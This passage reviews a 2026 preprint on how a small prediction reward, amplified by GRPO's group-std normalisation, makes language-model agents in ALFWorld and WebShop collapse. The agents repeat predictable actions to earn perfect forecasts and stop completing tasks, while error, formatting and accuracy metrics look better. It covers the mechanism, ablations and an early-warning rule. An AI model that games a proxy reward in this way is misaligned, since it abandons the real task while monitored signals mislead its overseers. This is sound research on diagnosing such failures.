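Wang replayed 12 episodes with the collapsed 1.7B agent and 12 with a healthy agent of the same size. The collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy agent.

The agent can predict these features well by staying put, since its location stays the same if it doesn't move and the containers' state stays the same if it leaves them alone. ALFWorld is a static environment in Berseth and colleagues' sense because nothing changes until the agent acts, so the agent can keep examining the same shelf.

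The collapsed agent looked better than the healthy one on surface measures. Only 0.5% of its commands were invalid, or about one every four episodes, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent. The collapsed agent also wrote every forecast in the required format, and the forecasts were right. A developer who monitored errors, formatting and prediction accuracy would have seen all three improve while the agent stopped doing chores.

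Some of this low error rate probably comes from the penalty for invalid commands, which an agent can avoid by repeating a valid one. The penalty can't be the whole cause of the collapse, since the baseline agents had the same penalty and didn't collapse. An agent that hasn't collapsed will also make some mistakes, because it has to try things to find the mug and some of them won't work.

### The same reward in an online shop

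A kitchen where nothing moves might make this failure unusually likely, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Wang repeated the experiment with the 4B model in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request. Episodes last at most 15 steps. The task reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the request, so a near miss earns partial reward, which it doesn't in ALFWorld. Only a perfect match counts as a success.

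| Version of the shop | Without prediction reward | With prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small: 1,000 products | 60.4% | 1.0% |
| Full: 1.18 million products, requests written by people | 29.2% | 0.5% |

(The figures are averages over the last six tests in training. A larger test on 200 requests gave nearly the same results.)

The two versions failed in different ways. In the full shop, the agent performed about as well as its baseline for about 60 steps, then declined, and had no successes from about step 105 onwards. This resembles the ALFWorld result, but without the early rise. In the small shop, the agent performed poorly from the start, and its best test score was 9.4%. Its commands were valid throughout, so garbled output didn't cause the failure.

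The easier shop had the worse start, which is surprising. Wang attributes the difference to how much the task scores varied between attempts at the same request, relative to how much the prediction rewards varied. This fits the proposed mechanism, but Wang offered it to explain two single runs, and other differences between the shops could matter too. The WebShop runs do show that the failure can occur without an all-or-nothing task reward or a house full of unopened cupboards.

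In a third environment, HiddenRule-Gym, the same reward did not visibly reduce the success rate, because the baseline agent rarely succeeded anyway. Wang built this synthetic world of rooms and devices, in which the agent has to work out a hidden rule. The 1.7B baseline succeeded 10.7% of the time, hardly better than the 7.7% of an agent acting at random. With the prediction reward, prediction accuracy reached 99% within about 20 steps, but success was 14.3%, too close to the baseline to count as a difference. Meanwhile, the agent's score on questions about the state of its world fell from 0.51 to 0.24, as it learned to predict the features it was rewarded for and lost track of the rest.

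### Seeing a collapse coming

Wang also looked for signs that would warn a developer before success disappears. The resulting rule raises an alarm once a run has shown all of the following:

1. The entropy of the agent's output has fallen.
2. Its forecasts are at least 95% accurate.
3. Its episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length, which in ALFWorld is 47.5 of the 50 steps.

Each sign is ambiguous alone. Any beginner that keeps failing has long episodes, and accurate forecasts are what the designer wanted. Low entropy is especially misleading, since it fell to 0.095 in one healthy run while the agent was doing well, and to 0.04 in another just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The combination is stronger evidence, because an agent that understood the house so well should be finishing chores early. The rule comes close to defining the dark room in measurable terms.

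Wang set the thresholds using four runs that had collapsed, then applied the rule once to fourteen others. Three of these had collapsed, and the rule raised an alarm in each, 73, 53 and 13 steps before the success rate fell permanently to nearly zero. It also raised an alarm in one of the eleven runs that had stayed healthy in training. That agent was rewarded for its own stated confidence. It had matched its baseline in the small tests, but on the 140 chores it scored 38.6%, against an average of 44.1% for the three 4B baselines. The gap could be chance, so the alarm may have been false or may have detected a real weakness.

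Three detections are too few to estimate how often the rule would miss a collapse. Wang did not score it on five later collapses, including those in the second 4B run and both WebShop runs. It could have helped little in the small shop, where the agent did badly from the start. Two of the eleven healthy runs had influenced the rule's design, so only nine provide an independent check on false alarms. The rule would also miss the collapses Wang later saw in two runs with prediction as a training loss, because their episodes did not grow to full length.

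A warning of thirteen steps may also be too short to save the agent in training. In the three main runs, success fell to zero about 10 to 40 steps after it began to decline, so the alarm could come when the decline is already under way. Wang found no way to rescue a policy once it had collapsed. Even a late alarm is useful to a developer who has kept earlier copies of the model, because they can return to one of them.

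### How far to trust the result

The study is a July 2026 preprint by one independent researcher. All the main comparisons use Qwen3 models, one agent framework and essentially one prediction design. Most variants ran only once, so numbers from those runs, such as the step at which a model collapsed or the height of its early peak, could easily differ in a repeat.

The evidence for the collapse itself is stronger. An agent that fails all 140 chores very probably has a true success rate below 2.7%, whereas the three 4B baselines scored 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6%. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain that gap. Wang counts eleven runs that kept this form of reward under GRPO's usual rescaling, across different model sizes and training settings, and all of them collapsed.

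The training budget is a more serious reservation. Wang used 32 attempts per training step, a quarter of the full budget in published ALFWorld studies, to fit fourteen comparable runs within a fixed amount of computing. Published agents trained with GRPO at the full budget complete roughly 73% to 83% of the chores, though they use different models. Wang's agents had the same budget with and without the prediction reward, so the comparison between them is fair. But if collapse really depends on how quickly an agent learns the task, an agent trained at full budget might learn fast enough to avoid it. The experiments don't show whether the reward would do the same harm at full budget.

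Two of Wang's practices make the study more credible than its size suggests. Wang registered each prediction by publishing a digital fingerprint of it before the run had finished, so that nobody could change it later without detection. This is weaker than registering it before the run starts, since early results may already be visible. The published list includes predictions that failed, such as the one about the largest model. Wang also improved on the first version of the paper, which had only promised the code, by releasing it and adding the WebShop experiments and repeat runs.

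A limited search found no independent replication and no published criticism. A first check would need little compute. The 1.7B runs used two 32-gigabyte graphics cards, and the collapse at that size was complete within the first 30 of 150 training steps.

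## How could such a small prediction reward take over the training?

Wang's agents gave up chores worth 10, although the prediction reward could total at most 0.1 per episode. This could happen because GRPO rescales rewards.

### Why the reward looked safe

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning towards the task, and it can easily go wrong. If a designer pays a kitchen robot 1 each time it picks up a mug, the robot can earn more by picking up and dropping the same mug all day than by washing it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

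F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, which is at most 1, sets how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1, and the potential is 1 while the robot holds the mug and 0 otherwise. The robot earns 1 for picking the mug up and loses 1 for dropping it, so the trick no longer pays.

Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the last potential minus the first. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, and the designer can set the last potential to zero in every episode. The extra rewards then change every policy's return by the same amount, so whichever policy was best without them is still best with them, a result called the invariance theorem.

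Wang's reward, 0.1 times the change in forecast accuracy, has the same form, with accuracy as the potential. But as Wang explains, the theorem requires a potential that doesn't depend on the policy. Two agents looking at the same fridge have different accuracies if one forecasts better. An agent can also raise its accuracy by changing its forecasts without changing anything in the kitchen. Accuracy also doesn't return to zero at the end of the episode, so the agent keeps whatever it gained by finishing at a predictable moment. Earlier researchers had shown that potentials that change during training can break the guarantee, and Forbes and colleagues (2024) found a way to restore it for some intrinsic rewards. According to Wang, none of this work considered GRPO's rescaling.

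Even without the theorem, an episode's prediction rewards total between −0.1 and 0.1, so an agent that maximised its total reward would give up at most 0.2 of its other rewards for better forecasts. That would lower its success rate by at most two percentage points, but Wang's 4B agent lost more than forty points.

### How the coefficient cancels

To learn from an attempt, a training algorithm needs to know whether it went better or worse than expected. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train a critic to estimate the expected reward. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 in their work on DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. As *Part I* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, explains, GRPO's comparison between attempts at the same task replaces the critic. If attempt i earned R_i, its advantage is

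A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (σ + ε)

where σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its rewards spread. The code adds a tiny number ε (one millionth in Wang's runs) so that it never divides by zero. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. Dividing by σ is group-std normalisation.

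Now take an all-fail group, in which no attempt completed the chore. Every attempt has the same task reward, C. Let s_i be the sum of the changes in accuracy over attempt i, and λ the coefficient that multiplies them, which is normally 0.1. Leaving the penalty for invalid commands aside for the moment,

R_i = C + λs_i

mean of R = C + λ × (mean of s)

σ of R = λ × (σ of s)

and so

A prediction reward with a small weight λ can dominate an update when advantages are normalized within a group of samples. If every sample in the group earns the same task reward, subtracting the group mean removes that reward, and only differences in the prediction score s remain. The advantage of sample i is then A_i = λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λ × (σ of s) + ε) ≈ (s_i − mean of s) / (σ of s), where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As long as λ × (σ of s) is much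 larger than ε, λ cancels, so reducing the weight barely changes the advantages.

The coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels as long as the standard deviation is much larger than ε. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth also cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, so the update stays the same.

Suppose the four attempts accumulate scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The table shows their advantages if all four fail, and if the fourth succeeds and earns 10.

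| Accumulated score | All fail, λ = 0.1 | All fail, λ = 0.01 | Fourth succeeds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.579 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.572 |
| 0.1 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −0.581 |
| 0.8 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.732 |

When every attempt fails, the training algorithm strongly reinforces the fourth for its improved forecasts. When the fourth succeeds, its reward of 10 raises the standard deviation from 0.027 to 4.35, and dividing by this larger number nearly eliminates the prediction differences among the other three. The normalized gap between the second and third attempts falls from 1.46 to 0.009. The coefficient also matters again, because cutting the prediction reward to a tenth would now cut that gap to a tenth.

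All-fail groups are common when success is rare. An agent that succeeds one time in ten fails all four attempts at a chore about 66% of the time, if all the chores are equally hard. Each all-fail group pushes the agent towards predictable behaviour, which makes success rarer and all-fail groups more common. Wang reconstructed the share of all-fail groups in the original 4B run and found that it rose from about 65% to over 90%. In two later runs with direct measurements, the share reached 100% around when test success reached zero, and stayed there. In healthy runs it fell to around 25%.

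### Single steps in one pool

The worked example treats each attempt as one item, but Wang's software treated each step as a separate item with its own reward. It pooled all the steps from the four attempts at a chore (up to 4 × 50 = 200 steps) and computed one mean and one standard deviation for the pool.

The measured advantages fit this account. The largest possible advantage in a pool of n items is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four items and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction in all-fail groups, which would be impossible if the software had compared four whole attempts. (This limit applies if the code divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. The table above divides by n, for which the limit is 1.73. With n − 1, its all-fail advantages would be −0.63, 0.32, −0.95 and 1.26. *OR Else* (2026) also notes that the estimate depends on this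 convention.)

Advantages of this size don't require large rewards. A pool of 200 steps, all from failed attempts, might contain two steps where accuracy jumps from 0 to 1, two where it falls from 1 to 0, and no other changes. Those four steps have rewards of 0.1 or −0.1, and the pool's standard deviation is only 0.014, so their advantages are about 7 and −7. If accuracy changed at twenty steps instead, the advantages would be about 3 and −3. The advantage for each remaining change therefore grows in magnitude as an agent becomes more predictable. If the pool included a success, a reward of 0.1 would give an advantage of at most about 0.14.

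The bound of 0.1 on the episode's total prediction reward probably does little to limit the reward's effect on training when the software credits each step only with its own prediction reward, even though the bound seemed to make the reward safe. This is an inference from Wang's description of the software, and no experiment has isolated the effect.

Suppose an agent in front of a familiar shelf has an accuracy of 1. When it opens an unfamiliar cupboard, its accuracy falls to 0.4, then returns to 1 at the next step. The two rewards are −0.06 and 0.06, which add up to zero, as we would expect from the bound. But they come at different steps, so the algorithm discourages opening the cupboard and encourages whatever the agent did next. These effects don't cancel, because they change the probabilities of different actions in different situations.

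The previous accuracy is also already fixed when the agent acts, so subtracting it can't change which action is better. Each update therefore favours the action with the highest immediate accuracy, much like a plain accuracy reward for an agent that looks only one step ahead. This would explain how the agents could end up in a place that earned them almost nothing. Once accuracy stays at 1, remaining there earns zero, but leaving usually earns a negative reward immediately.

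*SocialRL* (2026), which trains language models for social interaction over several turns, also computes one mean and standard deviation over all the turns in a group. But it credits each turn with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. Under that rule, the agent that opened the cupboard would also get credit for most of the recovery. But crediting single steps can't be enough to cause the collapse, because Wang's runs without group-std normalisation also credited single steps and didn't collapse.

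### The penalty in the same pool

The prediction reward is not the only thing that varies in an all-fail group, because the agent also loses 0.1 for each invalid command. If p_i is the total penalty in attempt i, the numerator of the advantage becomes

λ(s_i − mean of s) − (p_i − mean of p)

and σ measures the spread of both terms together. The prediction reward controls the update only if its differences outweigh those in the penalty. If the penalty differences are much larger, the advantage is approximately −(p_i − mean of p)/(σ of p), which contains no λ either. A run that behaves the same at several coefficients is therefore compatible with both cases, as Wang acknowledges.

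Wang's healthy 1.7B agent made invalid commands 17.3% of the time, which gives the penalty a standard deviation of about 0.038 per step. For a rough comparison, suppose the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 (a made-up figure). The prediction reward would then have a standard deviation of 0.03 at the usual coefficient, close to the penalty's, but only 0.003 at a coefficient of 0.01. At the lower coefficient, the penalty would dominate except in groups with almost no invalid commands, where the prediction reward could take over. Such groups become more common as the agent learns to avoid the penalty. At the collapsed agent's rate of 0.5%, about 37% of 200-step pools would contain no invalid commands.

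Wang could have measured how much of the spread came from each source, because the two rewards enter the code separately. But the runs recorded only the rewards' averages, so nobody knows when the prediction reward became dominant. The evidence that it caused the collapse is that the baseline agents had the same penalty and normalisation, and many all-fail groups early on, but didn't collapse.

### Changing one thing at a time

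Wang then varied the 4B set-up to find out which parts were necessary for the collapse. The first column of results averages the last six tests during training, and the second shows the larger test on 140 chores, for the runs where Wang did it. Each row is a single run, and all runs used the same random seed.

| Set-up | Last six tests | 140 chores |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
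| Prediction reward, coefficient 0.1, groups of 4 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Coefficient 0.03 | 0.0% | – |
| Coefficient 0.01 | 1.0% | – |
| Groups of 8 | 2.6% | – |
| Groups of 16 | 0.0% | – |
| Reward withdrawn gradually over the whole run | 0.0% | – |
| Reward withdrawn early | 40.1% | – |
| All-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Each reward normalised separately, with a cap | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| No division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
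| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Changing the coefficient made no visible difference to the advantages in all-fail groups. They measured about 7.2 at a coefficient of 0.1, 9.1 at 0.03 and 7.3 at 0.01, although the rewards differed by a factor of ten. Wang had preregistered a prediction of this result.

Larger groups should help if the problem is that four attempts give an unreliable standard deviation. They should also contain a success more often. At a 10% success rate, every attempt fails in about 66% of groups of 4, 43% of groups of 8 and 19% of groups of 16. Wang tried groups of 8 and 16, using fewer chores to keep the total at 32 attempts per training step. Both runs still collapsed. The run with groups of 8 reached zero success later than the original, but the run with groups of 16 reached it slightly earlier.

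In the most informative run, the only change was that the code still subtracted the group's mean but no longer divided by its standard deviation. Success went from about 1% to slightly above the baseline, and forecast accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.64 instead of rising to 1. In the worked example, the all-fail advantages without the division are only −0.02, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.04, while a successful fourth attempt has an advantage of 7.54. Groups with a success therefore dominate the training, as the designers intended, and lowering the coefficient now reduces the pressure to be predictable.

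The same change worked in the small version of the online shop, where the agent's success rate rose from 1.0% to 59.4%, close to the baseline's 60.4%. The division can do harm whenever prediction rewards vary more than task scores, and an all-fail group is the extreme case. Shopping attempts earn partial scores, so all-fail groups in the strict sense don't form in the shop, but Wang thinks prediction rewards still varied more than task scores there.

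Without the division, the prediction reward did no harm, but there is little evidence that it helped. The agent did about as well with the reward (51.6%) as without it (52.6%), and the larger test also showed no sign of a benefit. The only hint of one is that success rose about 20 training steps sooner in the run with the prediction reward, and that comes from a single pair of runs.

Dropping all-fail groups from training also prevented the collapse, even though the code still divided by the standard deviation. This supports the explanation, because the cancellation happens in those groups. Dropping them also discarded between 23% and 77% of the data at each training step. Wang calls the rescue partial because the agent finished ten points below its baseline, but the gap was only two points on the 140 chores, so dropping the groups may have hurt performance only slightly.

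Other methods discard such groups for a different reason. When success is the only reward, every attempt in an all-fail group gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. The 2025 training method DAPO therefore leaves out what *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), by Bay and Yearick, calls "silent" groups. A prediction reward creates differences within all-fail groups, so a filter that looks for identical total rewards would miss them. It would have to check task success instead.

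Normalising each reward separately seems like a natural compromise. *C-MORAL* (2026) does this when it trains language models to improve molecules on several properties at once. For each property m, the code computes

A_i(m) = (r_i(m) − mean of r(m)) / (σ(m) + ε)

which puts all the properties on the same scale. Wang adapted the idea by capping the prediction part at 0.1. The agent didn't collapse but did poorly. A second run looked better in the small tests, at 42.2%, but it scored only 32.1% on the 140 chores, against 40.7% for its baseline.

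The cap held, and prediction contributed only 0.066 to 0.077 to the advantages. That is less than the 0.098 it contributed in the harmless run without any division, so the size of the contribution alone doesn't determine the damage. Wang attributes the damage to the way separate normalisation still stretches tiny differences to a fixed size. If the differences in accuracy shrink to a hundredth of their size, their contribution stays near the cap, whereas without the division it would shrink to a hundredth too. Separate normalisation may also do damage by shrinking the task advantages (from 7.54 to 1.73 for the successful attempt in the example), which makes prediction count for more relative to success.

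### Why timing matters

Phasing out the prediction reward as the agent learned didn't prevent failure in Wang's experiment. The coefficient fell smoothly to zero over all 150 training steps, but the success rate began to decline at about step 57, when the coefficient was still 0.068, and reached zero by about step 85. The cancellation explains why the smaller coefficient didn't help. The agent didn't recover in the last 30 steps, even though the coefficient was below 0.01.

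The same schedule avoided the collapse when Wang compressed it into the early period when the agent was still beating its baseline. That agent finished at 40.1%, but there is no sign that it ended up better off than an agent that had never had the reward. A designer would also have to know in advance when this early period ends, and its length varied between runs.

Wang also tried to repair an agent after it had collapsed. The second 4B run had been at zero success for 70 training steps when Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation and trained it for another 50. The advantages fell from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, so the amplification had stopped, but all eleven tests still showed zero success. By then the agent forecast perfectly and never completed a chore, so neither reward pushed it to change. To recover, it would have had to complete a chore by luck, which is unlikely for an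 agent that mostly repeats its last command.

### Other ways of computing the advantage

If dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the collapse, algorithms that don't do it should survive the same reward. Wang tested four alternatives to GRPO on the 4B model:

- GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) adds a second comparison between individual steps to the comparison between attempts, and keeps the division.
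- PPO subtracts a critic's estimate of the expected reward and uses no group statistics.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group and doesn't divide.
- REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which covers several different chores.

| Algorithm | Divides by the group's own standard deviation | With prediction reward | Own baseline |
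|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | Yes | 0.0% | – |
| PPO | No | 37.5% | – |
| RLOO | No | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | No | 48.4% | 55.2% |

GiGPO succeeded in 19% to 34% of test episodes for about 45 training steps and then collapsed in the familiar way. RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PPO did not collapse. Each algorithm was run only once and scored on the small tests, so the results can show which algorithms collapse but not which is best. RLOO and REINFORCE++ scored somewhat worse with the prediction reward than without it, but the differences could easily be due to chance. PPO was not run without the reward, so the reward may have lowered its score too.

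RLOO is a weak test of the explanation because it is nearly the same algorithm as GRPO without the division. With four attempts, subtracting the average reward of the other three from an attempt's reward gives exactly 4/3 of what you get by subtracting the average of all four. RLOO also avoided the failure, but this is closer to a repeat of the result for GRPO without the division than to new evidence.

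REINFORCE++ is more informative because it does divide by a standard deviation, that of the whole batch. A batch of 32 attempts usually includes a success even when most groups don't. At a 10% success rate, all 32 fail only about 3% of the time, so a reward of 10 nearly always keeps the standard deviation large. At a 2% success rate, all 32 would fail about half the time. In those batches, dividing by the standard deviation could magnify differences in the prediction reward, as it does in GRPO, so REINFORCE++ might not protect a weaker agent. Wang tested REINFORCE++ only on the 4B model.

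### Should anyone divide by the group's standard deviation?

The division has advantages in the setting Shao and colleagues designed it for. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains them for questions with a single correct answer, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

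Training moves the model in small steps along the slope of its expected reward. If the slope changes quickly, a large step can overshoot. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the slope can change only slowly when the reward's variance is small. The variance is small on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps on them, and dividing the reward by its standard deviation makes the steps larger. The learning speed they can guarantee is higher with this division than without it if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof also assumes that learning one question doesn't interfere with learning another.

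They tested this on grade-school maths problems with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The division made no difference for the first 100 training steps. By step 300, the model trained with it was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. The lead later narrowed but did not disappear. The division had no measurable benefit for a larger model that could already solve most of its training problems, as the theory predicts when the remaining problems are similar to each other.

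Liu and colleagues had argued a year earlier, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), that the division gives some questions too much weight because of their difficulty. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes it, along with a separate flaw that could make wrong answers longer and longer. Without the division, an algorithm increases the average of p. Bay and Yearick show that with it, the algorithm increases 2 arcsin √p instead, which has a slope of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The slope is 2 when p is 0.5, 3.3 when p is 0.1 and 10 when p is 0.01. *What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that questions the model gets right half the time, which carry the most information, get less weight than very easy and very hard ones.

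The factor that Ge and colleagues regard as a well-chosen step size is therefore the same one that Liu and colleagues regard as a distortion of the goal. Which effect matters more is an empirical question, and the maths experiments support using the division as long as the questions differ in difficulty.

The objection is stronger when the outcome being predicted is random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded them with the log score. The log score is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities should earn the highest reward on average. But models trained with GRPO became extremely overconfident.

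Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a group contains two forecasts, an honest one of 0.7 and a bolder one of 0.9. If the event happens, the bolder forecast scores 0.25 higher, and if it doesn't, 1.10 lower. On average the difference is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15, so the honest forecast does better. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, which removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong. The bolder forecast then gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and training favours it.

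In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove the forecasts to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when Bereket and Leskovec removed the division. They also trained the 4B Qwen3 model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO did about as well as the version of GRPO without the division. All the methods were about equally good at guessing the more likely outcome, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

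*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents and also leaves out the division, shows that overconfidence is only one possible result of dividing. With the division, the reward favours honest probabilities only if the scores have the same spread whatever the outcome. Otherwise, the division can make forecasts overconfident or underconfident, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

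The case for dividing by the standard deviation therefore depends on what makes rewards differ within a group. In Ge and colleagues' setting, the standard deviation depends only on the model's chance of success, and an all-fail group, where every attempt fails, has no effect because all its rewards are equal. When events are random, the standard deviation also depends on which outcome happened to occur. In Wang's all-fail groups, it reflected differences in forecasts and invalid commands, so it carried no information about how to learn the chore.

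The division may have hurt Wang's agents even without a prediction reward. The one agent trained without the division or a prediction reward completed 57.9% of the 140 chores, while the three baselines with the division completed between 40.7% and 48.6%. One possible reason is that, in the baselines' all-fail groups, the division magnified the small penalty for invalid commands in the same way, so early training mostly taught the agents to type valid commands.

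## Which prediction signals are dangerous, and which have worked?

Wang proposes the variance criterion, a rule for judging an extra reward before using it. When the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the extra reward is dangerous as long as it still varies within groups and that variation outweighs all other variation. The reward's size and frequency don't matter.

For example, suppose four failed attempts earn prediction rewards of 0.099, 0.099, 0.099 and 0.100. After the division, the last attempt's advantage is 2.31 higher than each of the others, although its reward was only 0.001 higher. Now suppose the first attempt also typed an invalid command and lost 0.1. The difference in advantage between the second and last attempts falls to 0.02, even though the forecasts are unchanged, because the penalty now accounts for nearly all the variation in the group's rewards.

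### Why Wang revised the criterion

The first version of the criterion considered only the differences in reward that remain once the agent has mastered the signal. If every attempt eventually earns the same reward, subtracting the group's mean leaves zero, so Wang expected such a reward to be safe. Three of Wang's preregistered predictions relied on this reasoning, but in two of those tests the agent's scores never stopped varying.

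The original prediction reward shows another problem with looking only at the end of training. Once the collapsed agent forecasts perfectly, its accuracy no longer changes and every attempt earns zero, so the reward would look harmless. But it caused the collapse earlier, while accuracy still varied. The revised criterion therefore tracks the differences throughout training.

This makes it more realistic but harder to use in advance, because a designer has to guess how long the differences will last and what else will vary during that time. During training, the share of groups in which every attempt fails gives a rough indication in ALFWorld, but not in the online shop, where attempts earn partial scores.

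### Four other rewards

Wang tested the criterion by giving the 4B model four other rewards in ALFWorld, keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Differences within groups | Under the agent's control | Last six tests | 140 chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction reward | Last until the collapse | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Stated confidence | Vanish almost at once | Yes | 49.5% | 38.6% |
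| Recall questions | Shrink slowly | Yes | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Clipped accuracy progress | Persist | Yes | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| Random noise | Persist | No | 23.4% | – |
| None (baseline) | – | – | 49.5% | 42.9% |

(The baseline is the run with the same random seed. All three baselines together average 44.1% on the 140 chores.)

Stated confidence is the easiest of these rewards to exploit, since an agent can claim to be certain whatever it does. The agent's confidence reached its maximum almost immediately. After that, every attempt earned the same confidence reward, so the reward no longer favored one attempt over another. If the criterion is right, the reward did little harm because the agent exploited it so quickly. The agent's lower score on the 140 chores could be due to chance.

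Wang expected the agent to master the recall reward's questions quickly, but its accuracy climbed slowly from 0.65 to 0.95, so the differences lasted and the revised criterion implied damage. The small tests showed a drop of about five points, but the agent matched the baselines' average on the 140 chores. Wang counts this as a case where the criterion predicted harm that didn't clearly occur. In unfamiliar rooms, however, the agent scored 33.6%, against an average of 41.9% for the baselines, so the reward may have done some harm.

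The clipped progress reward paid the agent when its accuracy rose and charged it nothing when accuracy fell:

0.1 × max(accuracy at this step − accuracy at the previous step, 0).

Wang expected the reward to fade as the agent approached perfect accuracy. But average accuracy levelled off at 0.92, and individual scores kept fluctuating around it. Each rise earned a reward and falls no longer carried a matching penalty, so the total could keep growing. An agent whose accuracy alternates between 0.7 and 1 for 50 steps collects about 0.75, whereas under the original reward it could collect at most 0.03. Near the end of training, Wang's agent was still earning about 0.0095 per step, or nearly 0.5 over a full episode. A second run ended at 34.4% in the small tests, compared with 39.1% for its baseline.

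Wang presents this reward as a test of whether designers should reward progress instead of accuracy. But it compares two moments in an episode, as the original reward did, so it is a poor test of the learning-progress rewards that Hou and colleagues studied. The result does confirm that counting only improvements can reward an agent for mere fluctuations.

### Can the agent control the reward?

For the noise test, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied as much from step to step. The agent had no early rise and finished 26 points below its baseline. Wang had predicted that it would collapse, but it never entered an absorbing state in 150 training steps.

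The division turned these random numbers into large advantages that encouraged some actions and discouraged others for no reason. This made the chores harder to learn, but it didn't consistently favour any behaviour. Wang therefore added a second condition. An agent becomes trapped only if its policy can also control the reward.

Wang admits that the two conditions together aren't enough to cause a trap. The agents with the recall and clipped progress rewards met both, and neither became trapped. Wang suggests that a trap may also require some useless behaviour that earns the most reward without reducing the task reward, but hasn't developed or tested this idea.

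The difference between the original and clipped rewards fits this suggestion. In the earlier example, the original reward penalized an agent by 0.06 for leaving a familiar shelf to open an unfamiliar cupboard. Under the clipped reward, opening the cupboard and staying at the shelf both earn zero, but the agent that opened the cupboard can then earn 0.06 when its accuracy recovers. A dark room therefore has no advantage over exploring. This may explain why the clipped reward hindered the agent without trapping it, but no experiment isolates the effect.

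The tests make the criterion plausible but don't establish it. Wang changed it twice in response to their results, so the same results can't also confirm the revised version. Most of the rewards were also tested in only one run. The criterion is most useful as a reason to suspect a reward. Meeting it doesn't guarantee a collapse, and Wang says it can't be used to certify a reward as safe.

### What is worth predicting?

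A reward can be harmless and still teach the agent nothing useful. Wang looked at this in HiddenRule-Gym, the synthetic world of rooms and devices, where it is possible to calculate exactly how much a set of features reveals about the state of the world. The measure, called coverage, is

C = I(Φ; s) / H(s).

H(s) is the entropy of the state s, and I(Φ; s) is how much of that uncertainty knowing the features Φ would remove. In a world of three independent switches, each equally likely to be on or off, features that reveal one switch have a coverage of one third.

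Wang trained the 1.7B model with prediction rewards for five sets of features, then tested each agent on 140 tasks with types of rules it hadn't seen in training.

| Coverage of the predicted features | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 26.4% |
| 0.48 | 34.3% |
| 0.66 | 13.6% |
| 0.86 | 22.1% |
| 0.90 | 10.7% |
| No prediction reward | 10.7% |

The agent did best when it had to predict about half of the state information. When it had to predict 90%, its forecasts were only 70% to 80% accurate, and it did no better than the agent without a prediction reward. Wang concludes that predicting so much was beyond a model of this size. This failure differs from the dark-room problem, in which forecasts are easy and perfect.

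The comparison with the agent that had no prediction reward is confounded, because that agent trained with the division by the standard deviation, while the five agents in the coverage test trained without it. In ALFWorld, removing the division from an agent with no prediction reward raised its score by 3.1 points in the small tests and by 13.8 points on the 140 chores. A similar effect in the coverage test could account for much of the 23.6-point gap between 34.3% and 10.7%. Wang didn't run an agent with neither the division nor a prediction reward, which would have settled this.

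The comparison between coverages of 0.48 and 0.90 doesn't have this problem, because both agents trained without the division. The choice of features made a large difference here, but each result comes from one run. Wang treats the pattern at intermediate coverages, including the dip at 0.66, as unresolved.

The results were similar for questions about the state of the world. The agent trained at a coverage of 0.48 answered 61% correctly, compared with 40% for the agent without a prediction reward and 35% for the one trained at 0.90. Predicting a moderate amount seems to have helped the agent keep track of its surroundings, and predicting too much may have made it worse at this.

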